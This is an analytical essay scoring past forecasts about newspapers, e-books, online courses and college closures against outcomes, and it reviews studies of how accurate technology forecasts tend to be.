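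The New York Times aims to have 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027. After the third quarter of 2026 it had 13.76 million, of whom 540,000 took the printed paper (Owen 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). It added 420,000 digital subscribers that quarter, and at that pace it would reach 15 million around the middle of 2027, about six months early. Digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of the quarter's $768.5 million in revenue, or 55% (Katz 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*).

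These numbers don't show whether people will pay for general news, because the *Times* also sells games, recipes, product reviews and sport, and someone who pays only for the crossword counts as a subscriber. The company credits the combined package for much of its growth. The package resembles the old newspaper bundle, except that most of the revenue now comes from readers.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause | Winner |
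|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winer, 2002: weblogs outrank the *Times* in 2007 | Right | No figure; 4–1 or 3–2 | Right | Partly right: amateurs, but writing together | Wrong: Wikipedia |
| Publishers, 2015: Instant Articles bring readers and income | Wrong about income | No figure | No date; over half of the first partners had stopped by 2018 | Partly right: speed helped traffic but not income | Wrong: publishers gained little |
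| Mendelsohn, 2016: Facebook "all video" in five years | Right | About half, by time spent | Too early | Partly right: Facebook also promoted video | Named nobody |
| Mic, 2017: video becomes dominant | Right for Facebook | No figure | No date | Partly right: people watched, but Mic earned too little | Wrong: Mic collapsed |
| Sceptics, before 2011: readers will not pay for general news | Wrong for the *Times* | No figure | No date | Mostly wrong: a small paying minority was enough | Wrong about the *Times* |
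| *Times*, 2019: 10 million subscriptions by 2025 | Right | Exceeded | About two years early | Right, with help from other products | Right |

### What the *Times* can tell a local paper

The *Times* earns a little under $11 a month from each digital subscriber, or about $127 a year. If all of its digital subscribers were American, they would be about 5% of the country's adults. If the *Mercury News* also signed up 5% of the roughly 1.5 million adults around San Jose, at the same price, it would have 75,000 digital subscribers and earn about $9.6 million a year from them. Its revenue in 1998 was $288 million.

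That could still pay for a useful newsroom, but the paper would have to do without most of what makes the *Times* attractive. A recipe or a word game costs about the same to produce for a thousand subscribers as for ten million, and a local publisher has far fewer people to share the cost. Local papers do have one advantage over the *Times* of 2011, because few other sites cover their town council or school board. The sceptics' argument about free alternatives is therefore weakest for the papers with the smallest possible audiences.

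Going by the industry's figures, most of the gains seem to have gone to a few national papers. Digital subscribers to the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* make up about half of Pew's fuller circulation count for 2022. Readers' payments have risen since 2005, but the increase has replaced only a tiny part of the lost advertising revenue.

Publishers that depended on free traffic did not do well either. Reach, Britain's largest publisher of local and national news, reported a 14.5% fall in digital revenue in the first four months of 2023 and blamed changes at Facebook. Reach and another regional group, National World, cut hundreds of jobs and gave the loss of referral traffic as a reason, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Facebook traffic to news sites fell by 48pc in 2023, report reveals*.

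## Forecasts that e-books and online courses would replace print and universities

Around 2010, while newspapers were losing advertisers and record labels were losing sales, forecasters said digital technology would replace print books and universities next. These forecasts were much less accurate than earlier warnings about newspapers' classified advertising. In 2025 e-books made up only about a tenth of American publishers' revenue from trade books, the kind that ordinary readers buy. The United States has fewer colleges than it had in 2012, but online courses caused few of the closures.

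### The end of the printed book

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, told a conference of printers in 1995 that digital information would replace printed material in five years. The journalist who reported the speech hoped to hear him make the same forecast again in 2000, according to the predictions collected at Elon University. In October 2010, Negroponte told CNN that the physical book's days were numbered and that "it will be in five years" (Combs, 2010, *Will physical books be gone in five years?*). He had explained elsewhere that digital books would become the dominant form but print would not disappear completely. His reason was that printed books could not reach enough people, for example in Africa. That is a good reason to send e-books to people who have no books, but it gives an American who lives near a bookshop little reason to switch.

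The book trade disagreed about when, or whether, digital sales would overtake print. In 2008 the Frankfurt Book Fair surveyed more than 1,000 professionals from over 30 countries through its newsletter. About 40% expected digital sales to overtake print by 2018, and 27% thought they never would (TeleRead 2008). A year later about half chose 2018 and 22% said never, according to Digital Scholarship. In 2010 the consultant Mike Shatzkin told Publishers Weekly (2010) that it "may be sooner than that". Exhibitors at the 2008 fair had been more cautious and thought e-readers unlikely to replace the printed book (InternetNews, *Publishing World Eyes E-Book Readers’ Future*, 2008).

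In 2014 a partner at the accounting and consulting firm PwC told Publishers Weekly that the firm expected American consumer spending on print to fall by 6% a year, to $7.95 billion in 2018, when consumer books would reach a "tipping point". In Britain PwC expected e-books to grow from £380 million to £1 billion by 2018 while print fell by a third. Tim Waterstone, who founded the Waterstones bookshop chain, predicted that the e-book revolution would soon go into decline, according to *E-books to outsell print by 2018* (2014). By 2018 PwC instead expected printed books to grow by about 1% a year worldwide until 2022, according to *Gutenberg's Revenge* in its own magazine, strategy+business.

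American publishers' revenue from trade books was $21.7 billion in 2025, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*. Print accounted for 76.3% of that, or about $16.6 billion, and e-books of every kind brought in $2.2 billion. The e-book share of trade revenue has fallen from 17% in 2016 to 11%, judging by the association's monthly figures for January to October.

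PwC seems to have extrapolated from the readers who switched to e-books first. One of its partners said in 2014 that romance and science fiction were ahead and that children's books and books with colour photographs would "start to catch up". In 2025 digital formats, including audiobooks, made up nearly 29% of adult sales but 7.7% of children's sales (Publishers Weekly). E-books stopped gaining after they had nearly replaced the cheap mass-market paperback.

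### What the publishers' figures leave out

Authors who publish their own e-books do not report their sales to a trade association, so official figures could understate how far readers have switched to e-books. The 1,324 publishers that do report had trade sales of $9.77 billion in 2025, according to Shelf Awareness' *AAP Sales* (2026), so more than half of the association's $21.7 billion figure is estimated. Reported trade sales fell by 0.5% in 2025, while the fuller estimate rose by 2.7%.

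The association's statisticians draw on research into self-publishing, but outsiders can't tell how many self-published sales they count. For e-books to have overtaken print, the figures would have to omit about $14.4 billion of e-book sales a year, six and a half times what they include, which is very hard to believe. Counting copies instead of revenue would narrow the gap, since self-published e-books are usually cheap, so a forecaster who meant copies could claim to have come somewhat closer.

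Publishers also had less to lose from e-books than newspapers had from the web, because someone who buys an e-book still pays the publisher. PwC expected digital growth to more than offset the fall in print. If Negroponte had been right, printers and bookshops would have suffered most.

### Ten universities, or half as many colleges

In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford, helped teach a free online course on artificial intelligence that was open to anyone, and about 160,000 people signed up. He then co-founded Udacity, a company selling massive open online courses (MOOCs). In 2012 he told a reporter that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them. Investors had put more than $100 million into such companies by January 2014, according to eCampus News (2014).

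Thrun's forecast is still open because its deadline is 2062, but the decline so far has been much slower than it requires. The United States had 4,726 degree-granting colleges at the peak in 2012 and has about 3,700 now, according to Marcus (2026), in *More than a quarter of private colleges are at risk of closing*. That is a fall of about 1.7% a year, which would leave about 2,000 in 2062. Even if every other country closed all of its universities, the US number would have to fall by 15% a year from now on to reach Thrun's ten.

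Clayton Christensen was the Harvard professor known for the theory of *disruptive innovation*, in which cheap, simple products gradually replace established ones. In the early 2010s he predicted that half of American colleges would be bankrupt within nine years because online teaching was far cheaper (Washington Examiner's *Prediction*). In 2013 he and Michael Horn, a co-founder of the Christensen Institute, forecast in the *New York Times* that "the bottom 25% of every tier" would disappear or merge in ten to fifteen years. In a later column, quoted by Legal Insurrection's *Academics Who Predicted Closure of Private Colleges Stand By Their Analysis*, they conceded that they had "played with those predictions over time".

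The forecast of half was wrong, as the number of colleges has fallen by about 22% in fourteen years. The forecast of a quarter, which runs to 2028, looks nearly right, but most of the closures came from one kind of college. In a later update for the Christensen Institute, Horn counted 726 closures between the academic years 2013–14 and 2022–23, or 15% of the total, and 80% of those colleges were for-profit. Official figures from NCES, the US government's education statistics office, show 581 for-profit closures in those ten years, up from 86 in the ten years before. Closures of private nonprofit colleges rose from 57 to 141, and only four public colleges closed.

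Horn replies, fairly, that he and Christensen never said for-profit colleges would do well. But his update replaces the words "of every tier" with an ellipsis when quoting the 2013 forecast. Those words mean that for-profit closures cannot make up for a shortfall in closures among other colleges. About 8.4% of nonprofit colleges had closed by 2022–23, and Horn puts the figure at about 10% after adding later closures. Public systems have merged dozens of campuses, which counts towards the forecast, though Horn calls his count of about 60 rough and unscientific.

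A bet between two economists on college enrolment is a cleaner test. The latest figures available in October 2011 showed that 29.6% of Americans aged 18 to 24 attended four-year colleges in 2009. Caplan (2011) offered $100 at even odds that the share would be at least 26.7% in 2019, and named the government table that would settle the bet. David Henderson accepted because he expected cheaper credentials, campus politics and student debt to put people off. The share in 2019 was 30.4%. Henderson (2022) wrote, "I lost and I lost spectacularly." The rise could be sampling error, but Henderson needed a drop of about three points to win.

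When the columnist David Brooks joined those who thought universities would decline as daily newspapers had, Bryan Caplan (2012) complained that it was hard to get anyone to bet even $1 on it.

### Who finished the courses

In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) studied every course that Harvard and MIT had run up to May 2018 on edX, the platform the two universities founded. Their data cover 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. They calculated the share of each of three groups that passed.

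| Group | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| People who said they meant to finish | 11.5% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| People who paid for a certificate | 44.2% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

The table makes the platform's pass rates look higher because it leaves out people who never opened the course, about half of those who registered. About 1.8% of all registrations in 2017–18 ended in a pass. But registering was free and many people only wanted a look, so the 15% pass rate among people who meant to finish is a better measure of how well the courses served their students, though it is still very low.

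Few people came back. Of the 1.1 million who first signed up in 2015–16, 12% took another Harvard or MIT course the next year, compared with 38% of the first year's intake. The courses also missed the people they were supposed to reach. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the rival platform Coursera, had described a plan to attract people with little access to higher education. In 2017–18, 69% of the Harvard and MIT certificates went to people in the most developed countries, and 298, or 1.4%, to people in the least developed. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente acknowledge that other platforms may have had different results.

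Researchers tried to raise the pass rate with short exercises, such as asking students to plan their study time. Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* that planning exercises made students more active for the first few weeks but did not change how many finished. Exercises on why the course mattered to the student helped students in developing countries, but only in courses where those students were lagging behind.

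The platforms then turned to selling degrees for universities. Udacity had started doing this in 2013 with an online master's from Georgia Tech, and by October 2018 all the main providers had similar arrangements. An online MBA from Illinois cost $22,000, much less than most online professional degrees. The price fell, as Thrun's supporters had hoped, but universities still awarded the degrees.

More recently, the platforms have turned to employers. Coursera merged with its rival Udemy in 2026 and now describes the combined company as a skills platform with over 290 million learners. S&P Global (2026) expects the company to earn $596 million from businesses this year and $639 million from consumers. It also expects 260 million registered consumers, who would each bring in about $2.50 on average.

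### Why books and universities held out

When MOOCs were new, people often compared them to digital music. Clay Shirky wrote, "Our MP3 is the massive open online course", and "our Napster is Udacity", in a passage reprinted by Times Higher Education's *THE Scholarly Web* (2013). He thought universities would handle the change as badly as the record labels had. Three differences between the two cases might explain why universities didn't have to repeat the labels' mistakes.

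| Product | Who paid | Could a rival take the profitable part? | Did it certify anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Mostly advertisers | Yes, the classifieds | No |
| Albums | Listeners | Yes, the song they wanted | No |
| Encyclopedias | Parents | No separate part, but a home computer offered the same reassurance | No |
| Books | Readers | No, few people want one chapter of a novel | No |
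| Universities | Students, families and governments | Not so far, because the degree is the profitable part | Yes |

Newspapers were vulnerable partly because they depended on advertisers, who could leave while the readers stayed. But customers paid directly for albums and encyclopedias, and those businesses still collapsed. Direct payment doesn't protect a publisher when customers can get the same thing free or nearly free.

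More of the cases fit the explanation that an incumbent's fate depended on whether a rival could take the profitable part of its business. Shirky argued that MOOCs would unbundle the university, as iTunes had unbundled the album. Holbo's *Shirky, Udacity and the University* (2013) lists teaching, research, social life and credentials as the things a university sells together. MOOCs took the lectures out of that bundle, but students could already get lectures, or something like them, from a library book. In the comments on Holbo's post, one reader objected that a tune is an end in itself, whereas most people go to university to get a job. Another thought little would change until employers took alternative credentials as seriously as degrees. Encyclopedias fit the explanation less well, because they were ruined without being unbundled.

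Certification best explains why online courses have not replaced universities, and the edX figures support this. In 2013–14, people who paid for a certificate accounted for 5% of all passes. Four years later they were still under 5% of participants but accounted for about 70% of passes. They were probably more determined to begin with, so the certificate may not have made them work harder. But the people who stayed do seem to have wanted something to show an employer.

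Certification can't be the whole explanation. Printed books have done well without certifying anything. For-profit colleges also granted degrees, and 581 closed in a decade, after students became dissatisfied and regulators tightened the rules. A degree protects a college only if employers respect it and students can still borrow to pay for it.

### Late or wrong?

Horn's answer to the critics is that the forecasts were early. In *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (2018), he argued that disruption often takes a generation, and that loyal alumni, cautious employers and parents would slow it in education. He extended the deadline to twenty years, or 2033. He also noted that nearly 20% of students were by then on mostly online programmes. He had a point about online teaching, but Thrun was wrong about who would provide it, since some of the colleges that gained, such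 as Western Governors University, were nonprofits that already granted degrees.

The reply should be tested, because "not yet" can be repeated indefinitely. If Horn is right about 2033, closures among nonprofit colleges should soon speed up, since by his own arithmetic about 28 a year would have to close or merge. At least 16 announced closures in 2025, the same as in 2024, and fewer announced mergers (Times Higher Education's *The Colleges That Couldn't Survive 2025* (2025)). At 16 a year, the nonprofit sector would not lose a quarter of its 2013 colleges until about 2040. Horn nevertheless made a bolder forecast in December 2025, when he spoke of up to 40% of all colleges closing within five or six years, according to Institute for Business in Global Society's *Will 40% of U.S. colleges close?* (2025). If that includes the 15% he says have already gone, colleges would have to close or merge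 every year at roughly the record rate of 2018–19, when 236 closed.

A sharp rise in closures is possible. Huron, a consultancy that advises colleges, estimates that 442 of the 1,700 private nonprofits could close or merge within ten years. That is 26%, almost exactly the share Christensen and Horn gave. But Marcus reports that the main reason is a shortage of students. Births have fallen, the government has issued 36% fewer visas to new international students, and the share of school leavers who go to college fell from 70% in 2016 to 61% in 2023. Horn named rising costs and the falling number of 18-year-olds as causes in 2018, so he would deserve credit for those. Christensen's claim about online courses would need evidence that colleges are losing students to courses taken elsewhere and that employers are hiring people with those courses in place of graduates. The fall from 70% to 61% could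 be the beginning of that, or the missing students could have taken jobs.

In *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), on the prediction website Metaculus, forecasters gave a 60% chance that undergraduate enrolment will fall by more than 10% between 2024 and 2030. They gave a 22% chance that the share of college-age Americans in higher education will halve between 2011 and 2040. The second outcome would be much stronger evidence for Thrun and Christensen, because a fall in births can reduce enrolment but not the share of young people who enrol.

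The e-book forecasts are harder to defend. If they were wrong only about timing, e-books should be gaining share, but they have lost share since 2016. In 2025 trade e-book revenue grew by 3.0%, about the same as revenue from hardbacks and paperbacks combined. Digital audiobook revenue is growing faster, at 5.3%, but it is only $2.5 billion, and Negroponte's forecast was not about audiobooks.

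## Expert surveys and studies of forecast accuracy

Famous forecasts like Negroponte's and Thrun's are a poor sample, and a fairer test would score many forecasts by the same rule. Some researchers have collected forecasts about the internet without scoring them, and others have scored many technology forecasts, few of which concern newspapers, music or encyclopedias.

### What 1,286 people expected in 2004

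In September 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University emailed a 24-question survey about the next ten years of the internet. The first invitations went to 400 people who had published predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, according to Campus Technology's *We’d Like Your Opinion Updated* (2005). Recipients could forward the invitation to friends and colleagues, and 1,286 people had answered by 1 November. About half had been online before 1993.

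Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) warned in *The Future of the Internet* that their survey sample was not random, so they could not calculate a margin of error and the results described only the people who answered. People who wrote about the internet in 1992, and the friends they chose for the survey, probably expected more from it than most people did.

The respondents rated how much change the internet would bring to eleven institutions, from 1 for no change to 10 for "radical change". News organisations and publishing came first with an average of 8.46, and a third of respondents gave them a 10. Education came second (7.98), followed by workplaces (7.84), health care (7.63) and politics (7.39). Music, literature, drama, film and the arts were rated as one institution and came sixth (7.18). Religion came last (4.69).

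These ratings are hard to score because "radical change" could be for better or worse. A respondent who thought weblogs would revive journalism and one who thought newspapers would die could both have given news a 10. The ratings also don't show who respondents expected to benefit or what they expected to cause the change. One respondent rejected the question, arguing that the internet does not "bring" change to institutions that are themselves shaping it.

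Checking the order of the institutions requires first choosing a measure. The table uses income and the number of firms or colleges, which suit the three institutions for which forecasters made the most predictions with dates.

| Institution | Rank in 2004 | By about 2014 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and publishing | 1st | US newspaper advertising almost halved between 2005 and 2012 | Advertising down by about 80%, and dailies down from 1,566 to nearly 900 |
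| Education | 2nd | The number of US colleges was close to its 2012 peak | About 22% fewer colleges, mostly for reasons other than online courses |
| Music and the arts | 6th | Labels' worldwide revenue was at its lowest, in 2014 | Streaming earns 82% of American labels' revenue |

News deserved first place at both dates, although its category also included book publishers, whose business changed much less. The ranking put education too high and music too low. By 2026 music has a good claim to share first place, since American labels earn most of their money from streaming, which hardly existed in 2004.

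The respondents did not dismiss music, though. Almost two thirds of them rated the arts at 7 or more, and the gap between first and sixth place was only 1.3 points. The question also covered only the next decade, and by 2004 the original Napster had already shut down and CD sales had fallen a long way. Religion probably belongs near the bottom of the ranking, but it has no obvious equivalent of newspaper revenue to check this against.

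The mistake about education is more revealing. The same respondents were startled that schools and colleges had changed so little since the early 1990s, when many people had expected rapid change, yet they ranked education second for the following decade. Of those surveyed, 57% agreed that by 2014 most students would spend part of their school day in virtual classes, which did not happen until the pandemic closed schools in 2020. The Campus Technology columnist, who had dealt with the schools in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for years, thought the forecast far too optimistic for schools because teachers and administrators would resist.

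Fox and colleagues asked about fourteen such statements and admitted that some of them combined several claims. The percentages who agreed are also not probabilities, since each person who agreed might have been almost certain or barely persuaded. Half the respondents agreed that in 2014 most internet users would still be able to easily copy digital products through anonymous file-sharing networks. Only 32% agreed that more than half of American votes would be cast online by 2014, which did not happen.

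Some of the written answers were more specific than the ratings. James Brancheau, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expected future profits to go to "digital media titans" from outside the industry, and suggested Google and Starbucks. He was right about Google. In Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, which prints dozens of answers, Terry Pittman of AOL predicted that file sharing was partly a binge, and that the share of content people paid for would eventually return to roughly its level before Napster. The growth of paid subscriptions fits this prediction well, although Pittman gave no date and subscribers pay for access instead of buying copies.

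### Elon's collection of early predictions

The survey grew out of an attempt to repeat work by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who had collected 186 early predictions about the telephone. Lee Rainie, who directed the Pew project, suggested in 2001 that Elon do the same for the internet. Book and Frontani reported the first results, from 244 statements published between 1993 and 1995, in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002).

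Book, Frontani and twelve students searched a newspaper database for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast". They also tried older terms, such as "information superhighway". They concentrated on the *New York Times* and *Wired*, and added other newspapers and magazines and Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They then recorded who had made each prediction, its subject, and which of Pool's four types it belonged to:

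- People will use the internet in a certain way.
- People will use it in a certain way, and this will change society.
- Wide use of the internet will change society.
- Any other claim.

The researchers put Negroponte's forecast that people would have a personalised electronic newspaper in the first group. When they tested whether different coders classified the statements in the same way, agreement ranged from 89% to 100%.

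Most of Pool's telephone predictions involved economics, while the internet predictions were more often about the exchange of ideas and information. The newspaper forecasters of the 1990s similarly neglected money. Using *Wired* as a main source may have exaggerated the pattern, since a trade journal for advertisers would presumably have printed more about money.

Most of the predictions were worded in ways that made them impossible to grade, so Book and Frontani did not grade them. A few included numbers. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000, and in 1994 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted 300 million by the end of the decade. The true figure was around 400 million.

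The larger database began in the spring of 2003, when Janna Quitney Anderson, a professor at Elon, had a research class search government documents, conference proceedings, newsletters and the business press from 1990 to 1995. The students began with 400 experts and ended with more than 4,000 predictions by over 1,000 people. Anderson said that she and her colleagues were "struck by the prescience of many experts", according to Pew Research Center's *Technology experts and scholars foresee a bigger role for the internet*. Her remark doesn't give a success rate, because some of 4,000 predictions will look prescient whatever their average quality. Scoring a random sample of a few hundred would give an estimate of that rate.

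### Lists of technology forecasts, scored

The best-known test of this kind uses a 1967 list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thought "very likely" by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "a good prediction" or better.

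About 45% of the 1967 forecasts that Albright assessed proved right. The successes included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and the failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with about half or fewer in the eight other fields. Albright attributes this difference to the fact that computing power was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967, which gave forecasters a reliable trend to follow.

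Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were much less accurate than they expected. They listed 100 innovations as very likely and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of those claims. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. He also finds them overconfident on a more lenient reading, in which each item merely had a good chance. Their shorter list of "less likely" innovations supports the stricter reading, because they gave those items odds of up to five to one in favour and must have thought the 100 on the main list even more likely.

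The US Defense Department later paid the Tauri Group for a larger test, which began with 310 forecasts. Carie Mullins reported in 2012 that the team had extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess.

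The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that a product would appear in 2000, any year from 1997 to 2003 would count as a success, and any earlier or later year as a failure.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% or 39% of the time, and longer ones 14%. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

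*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, covers only forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and includes population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435, of which 35% succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

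| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Describing trends in words | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

By Mullins's count, all 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so the figures are weak evidence that consulting experts is a mistake. Perhaps RAND's experts were poor, or its questions unusually hard. Success rates varied almost as much between documents that used numerical trends as they did between methods. One NASA report had a success rate of 68%, and a United Nations report on agriculture had 20%.

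The success rate in this study barely changed with how far ahead the forecasts were. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond that. This is hard to reconcile with the drop to 14% that Fye and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that nearly a third of the 2018 sample concerned population, which changes slowly. Open Philanthropy had also picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour. The scoring rule favours distant forecasts too, because it allows an error of three years at ten years' distance and nine years at thirty.

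Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a far better result. They took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten US Army scientists judged the statements, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects.

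Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass. A technology counted if anyone in the world had demonstrated a finished system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, even if few people had adopted it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. Under this test, a 1985 forecast that people would read the news on home computers by 2005 would be correct, even if the forecaster had also expected newspapers to profit greatly from it.

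Kott and Perconti also point out that they did not count the important technologies that forecasters had missed, a gap common to such studies. Forecasters in the 1990s could have scored well on electronic newspapers without losing points for failing to predict Wikipedia.

### Were forecasts about information industries better than average?

In all three studies that compared them (Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti), forecasts about computers were more accurate than forecasts about other technology. This is only limited encouragement for anyone forecasting the future of newspapers or music. Most of the costly errors about information industries were in forecasts of what would earn money, such as whether publishers would profit from video, rather than of what would be technically possible, such as whether connections would be fast enough for it.

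*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts were barely more accurate than non-experts. The share of predictions that came true ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45% across fields, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

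Mullins found a similar pattern, with 37% of technology forecasts succeeding but only 18% of economic forecasts. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and games, which did relatively badly in general, so the subject may not fully explain the difference.

None of these studies has a category for newspapers, record labels or encyclopedias. For a rough comparison, the 30% rule is applied below to ten well-known, dated forecasts of specific events in information industries, with the windows calculated in whole years.

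| Forecast | Years that would count | When it happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kister, 1986: electronic encyclopedias equal print by 2000 | 1996–2004 | About 1994 | Failure |
| Fidler, 1992: tablets commonplace by 2000 | 1998–2002 | After 2010 | Failure |
| Crichton, 1993: mass media gone by 2003 | 2000–2006 | Not yet | Failure |
| Sanger, 2001: 84,000 Wikipedia articles by 2008 | 2006–2010 | 2002 | Failure |
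| Winer, 2002: weblogs outrank the *Times* in 2007 | 2006–2008 | 2007 | Success |
| Goldman, 2005: Wikipedia fails by 2010 | 2009–2011 | Not yet | Failure |
| Crosbie, 2008: half of US dailies gone by 2019 | 2016–2022 | Not yet | Failure |
| Dawson, 2010: US newspapers "insignificant" by 2017 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2022 | Failure |
| Negroponte, 2010: the physical book gone by 2015 | 2014–2016 | Not yet | Failure |
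| Goldman Sachs, 2016: streaming earns labels $11 billion in 2020 | 2019–2021 | 2019 | Success |

Two of the ten forecasts succeeded. At the success rates Fye and colleagues found (38% for the eight shorter forecasts and 14% for the two longer ones), about three would be expected to. Ten forecasts with those rates would produce two or fewer successes by chance about 30% of the time, so the difference means very little. The choice of forecasts matters more. Writers still quote Crichton, Goldman and Negroponte largely because they were wrong, and without those three the success rate is two in seven, or 29%. Kister and Dawson missed by only a year or two.

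Forecasts about information industries may have been somewhat less accurate than technology forecasts in general, but there is too little data to establish this. The data do support the narrower claim that people predicted the technology better than they predicted what would happen to the businesses.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why the general success rates are shaky. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and a 45% success rate would be good for long shots but terrible for near certainties. They could also raise their scores by choosing easy questions, and there is usually no simple rival forecast to compare them with. Fye and colleagues and Mullins did compare forecasts with random guesses, but Open Philanthropy does not find those guesses convincing.

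Open Philanthropy thinks more highly of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions about events one to 25 years ahead. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years ahead, though by less than people often say. Tetlock and colleagues published results from the longer forecasts in 2023. The questions were about subjects such as elections, economic growth and military spending, so the results don't show how often forecasts about newspapers or music are right.

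## What the forecasting errors have in common

Success rates measure only how often forecasts fail, so the table scores twenty individual forecasts on the five checks to show what kinds of mistakes forecasters make. It leaves out forecasts that gave no date, such as Steve Jobs's dismissal of music subscriptions. "Too early" means the predicted date came before the event.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause | Winner |
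|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kister, 1986: electronic encyclopedias equal print by 2000 | Right | Too small | Six years too late | Partly right | None named |
| Fidler, 1992: newspapers on tablets by 2000 | Right | No figure | Ten years too early | Partly right | Wrong |
| Crichton, 1993: mass media gone by 2003 | Right for newspaper readers | Far too large | Far too early | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nielsen, 1998: most media formats gone by 2008 | Right | Far too large | Too early | Partly right | None named |
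| Forrester, 2000: labels lose $3.1bn by 2005 | Right | About right | Right | Disputed | Wrong |
| Sanger, 2001: 84,000 Wikipedia articles by 2008 | Right | 26 times too small | Six years too late | None given | None named |
| Winer, 2002: weblogs outrank the *Times* in 2007 | Right | No figure | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Jupiter, about 2002: US music sales over $16.5bn in 2006 | Wrong | At least 13% too large | No score | Wrong | None named |
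| Forrester, 2002: $2.06bn of digital music in 2007 | Right | 20% too large | Slightly too early | None given | None named |
| Goldman, 2005: Wikipedia fails by 2010 | Wrong | No score | Not yet | Wrong | None named |
| Fine, 2006: print advertising falls 1.5% a year | Right | Far too small | Far too slow | Right | None named |
| Crosbie, 2008: half of US dailies gone by 2019 | Right | Too large | Too early | Partly right | None named |
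| McIntyre, 2009: eight of the fifty largest dailies gone in 18 months | Right | Far too large | Too early | Partly right | None named |
| Dawson, 2010: US newspapers "insignificant" by 2017 | Right | Too large | Three to five years too early | Too vague to test | None named |
| Negroponte, 2010: the physical book gone by 2015 | Wrong after 2016 | Far too large | Not yet | Wrong | None named |
| Henderson, 2011: college attendance falls by 2019 | Wrong | No score | No score | Wrong | None named |
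| Christensen and Horn, 2013: a quarter of colleges gone by 2028 | Right | 15% by 2023 | Open | Mostly wrong | None named |
| Mendelsohn, 2016: Facebook "all video" by 2021 | Right | Twice too large | Too early | Partly right | None named |
| Goldman Sachs, 2016: streaming earns labels $11bn in 2020 | Right | Slightly too small | A year too late | Right | Mostly right |
| *Times*, 2019: 10 million subscriptions by 2025 | Right | Slightly too small | Two years too late | Right | Right |

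Sixteen of the twenty forecasts got the direction right. Only four came within about 20% on size: Forrester's two, Goldman Sachs's and the *Times*'s. Those four and Winer's came within about two years on timing.

### The direction was the easy part

Many forecasters got the direction right by assuming that a visible trend would continue. McIntyre and Dawson wrote after newspaper advertising had begun to collapse, and Mendelsohn wrote when people were already watching far more video on Facebook. According to Clemson University's lecture notes *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, it is fairly easy to predict that a trend will continue and harder to predict when it will change.

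Forrester deserves more credit because it forecast large losses for the record labels in 2000, when American sales had reached a record only the year before. Fine also expected print advertising to fall, just after newspapers had had their best year. But Goldman expected Wikipedia to decline and Henderson expected college attendance to fall, and neither happened by the agreed date.

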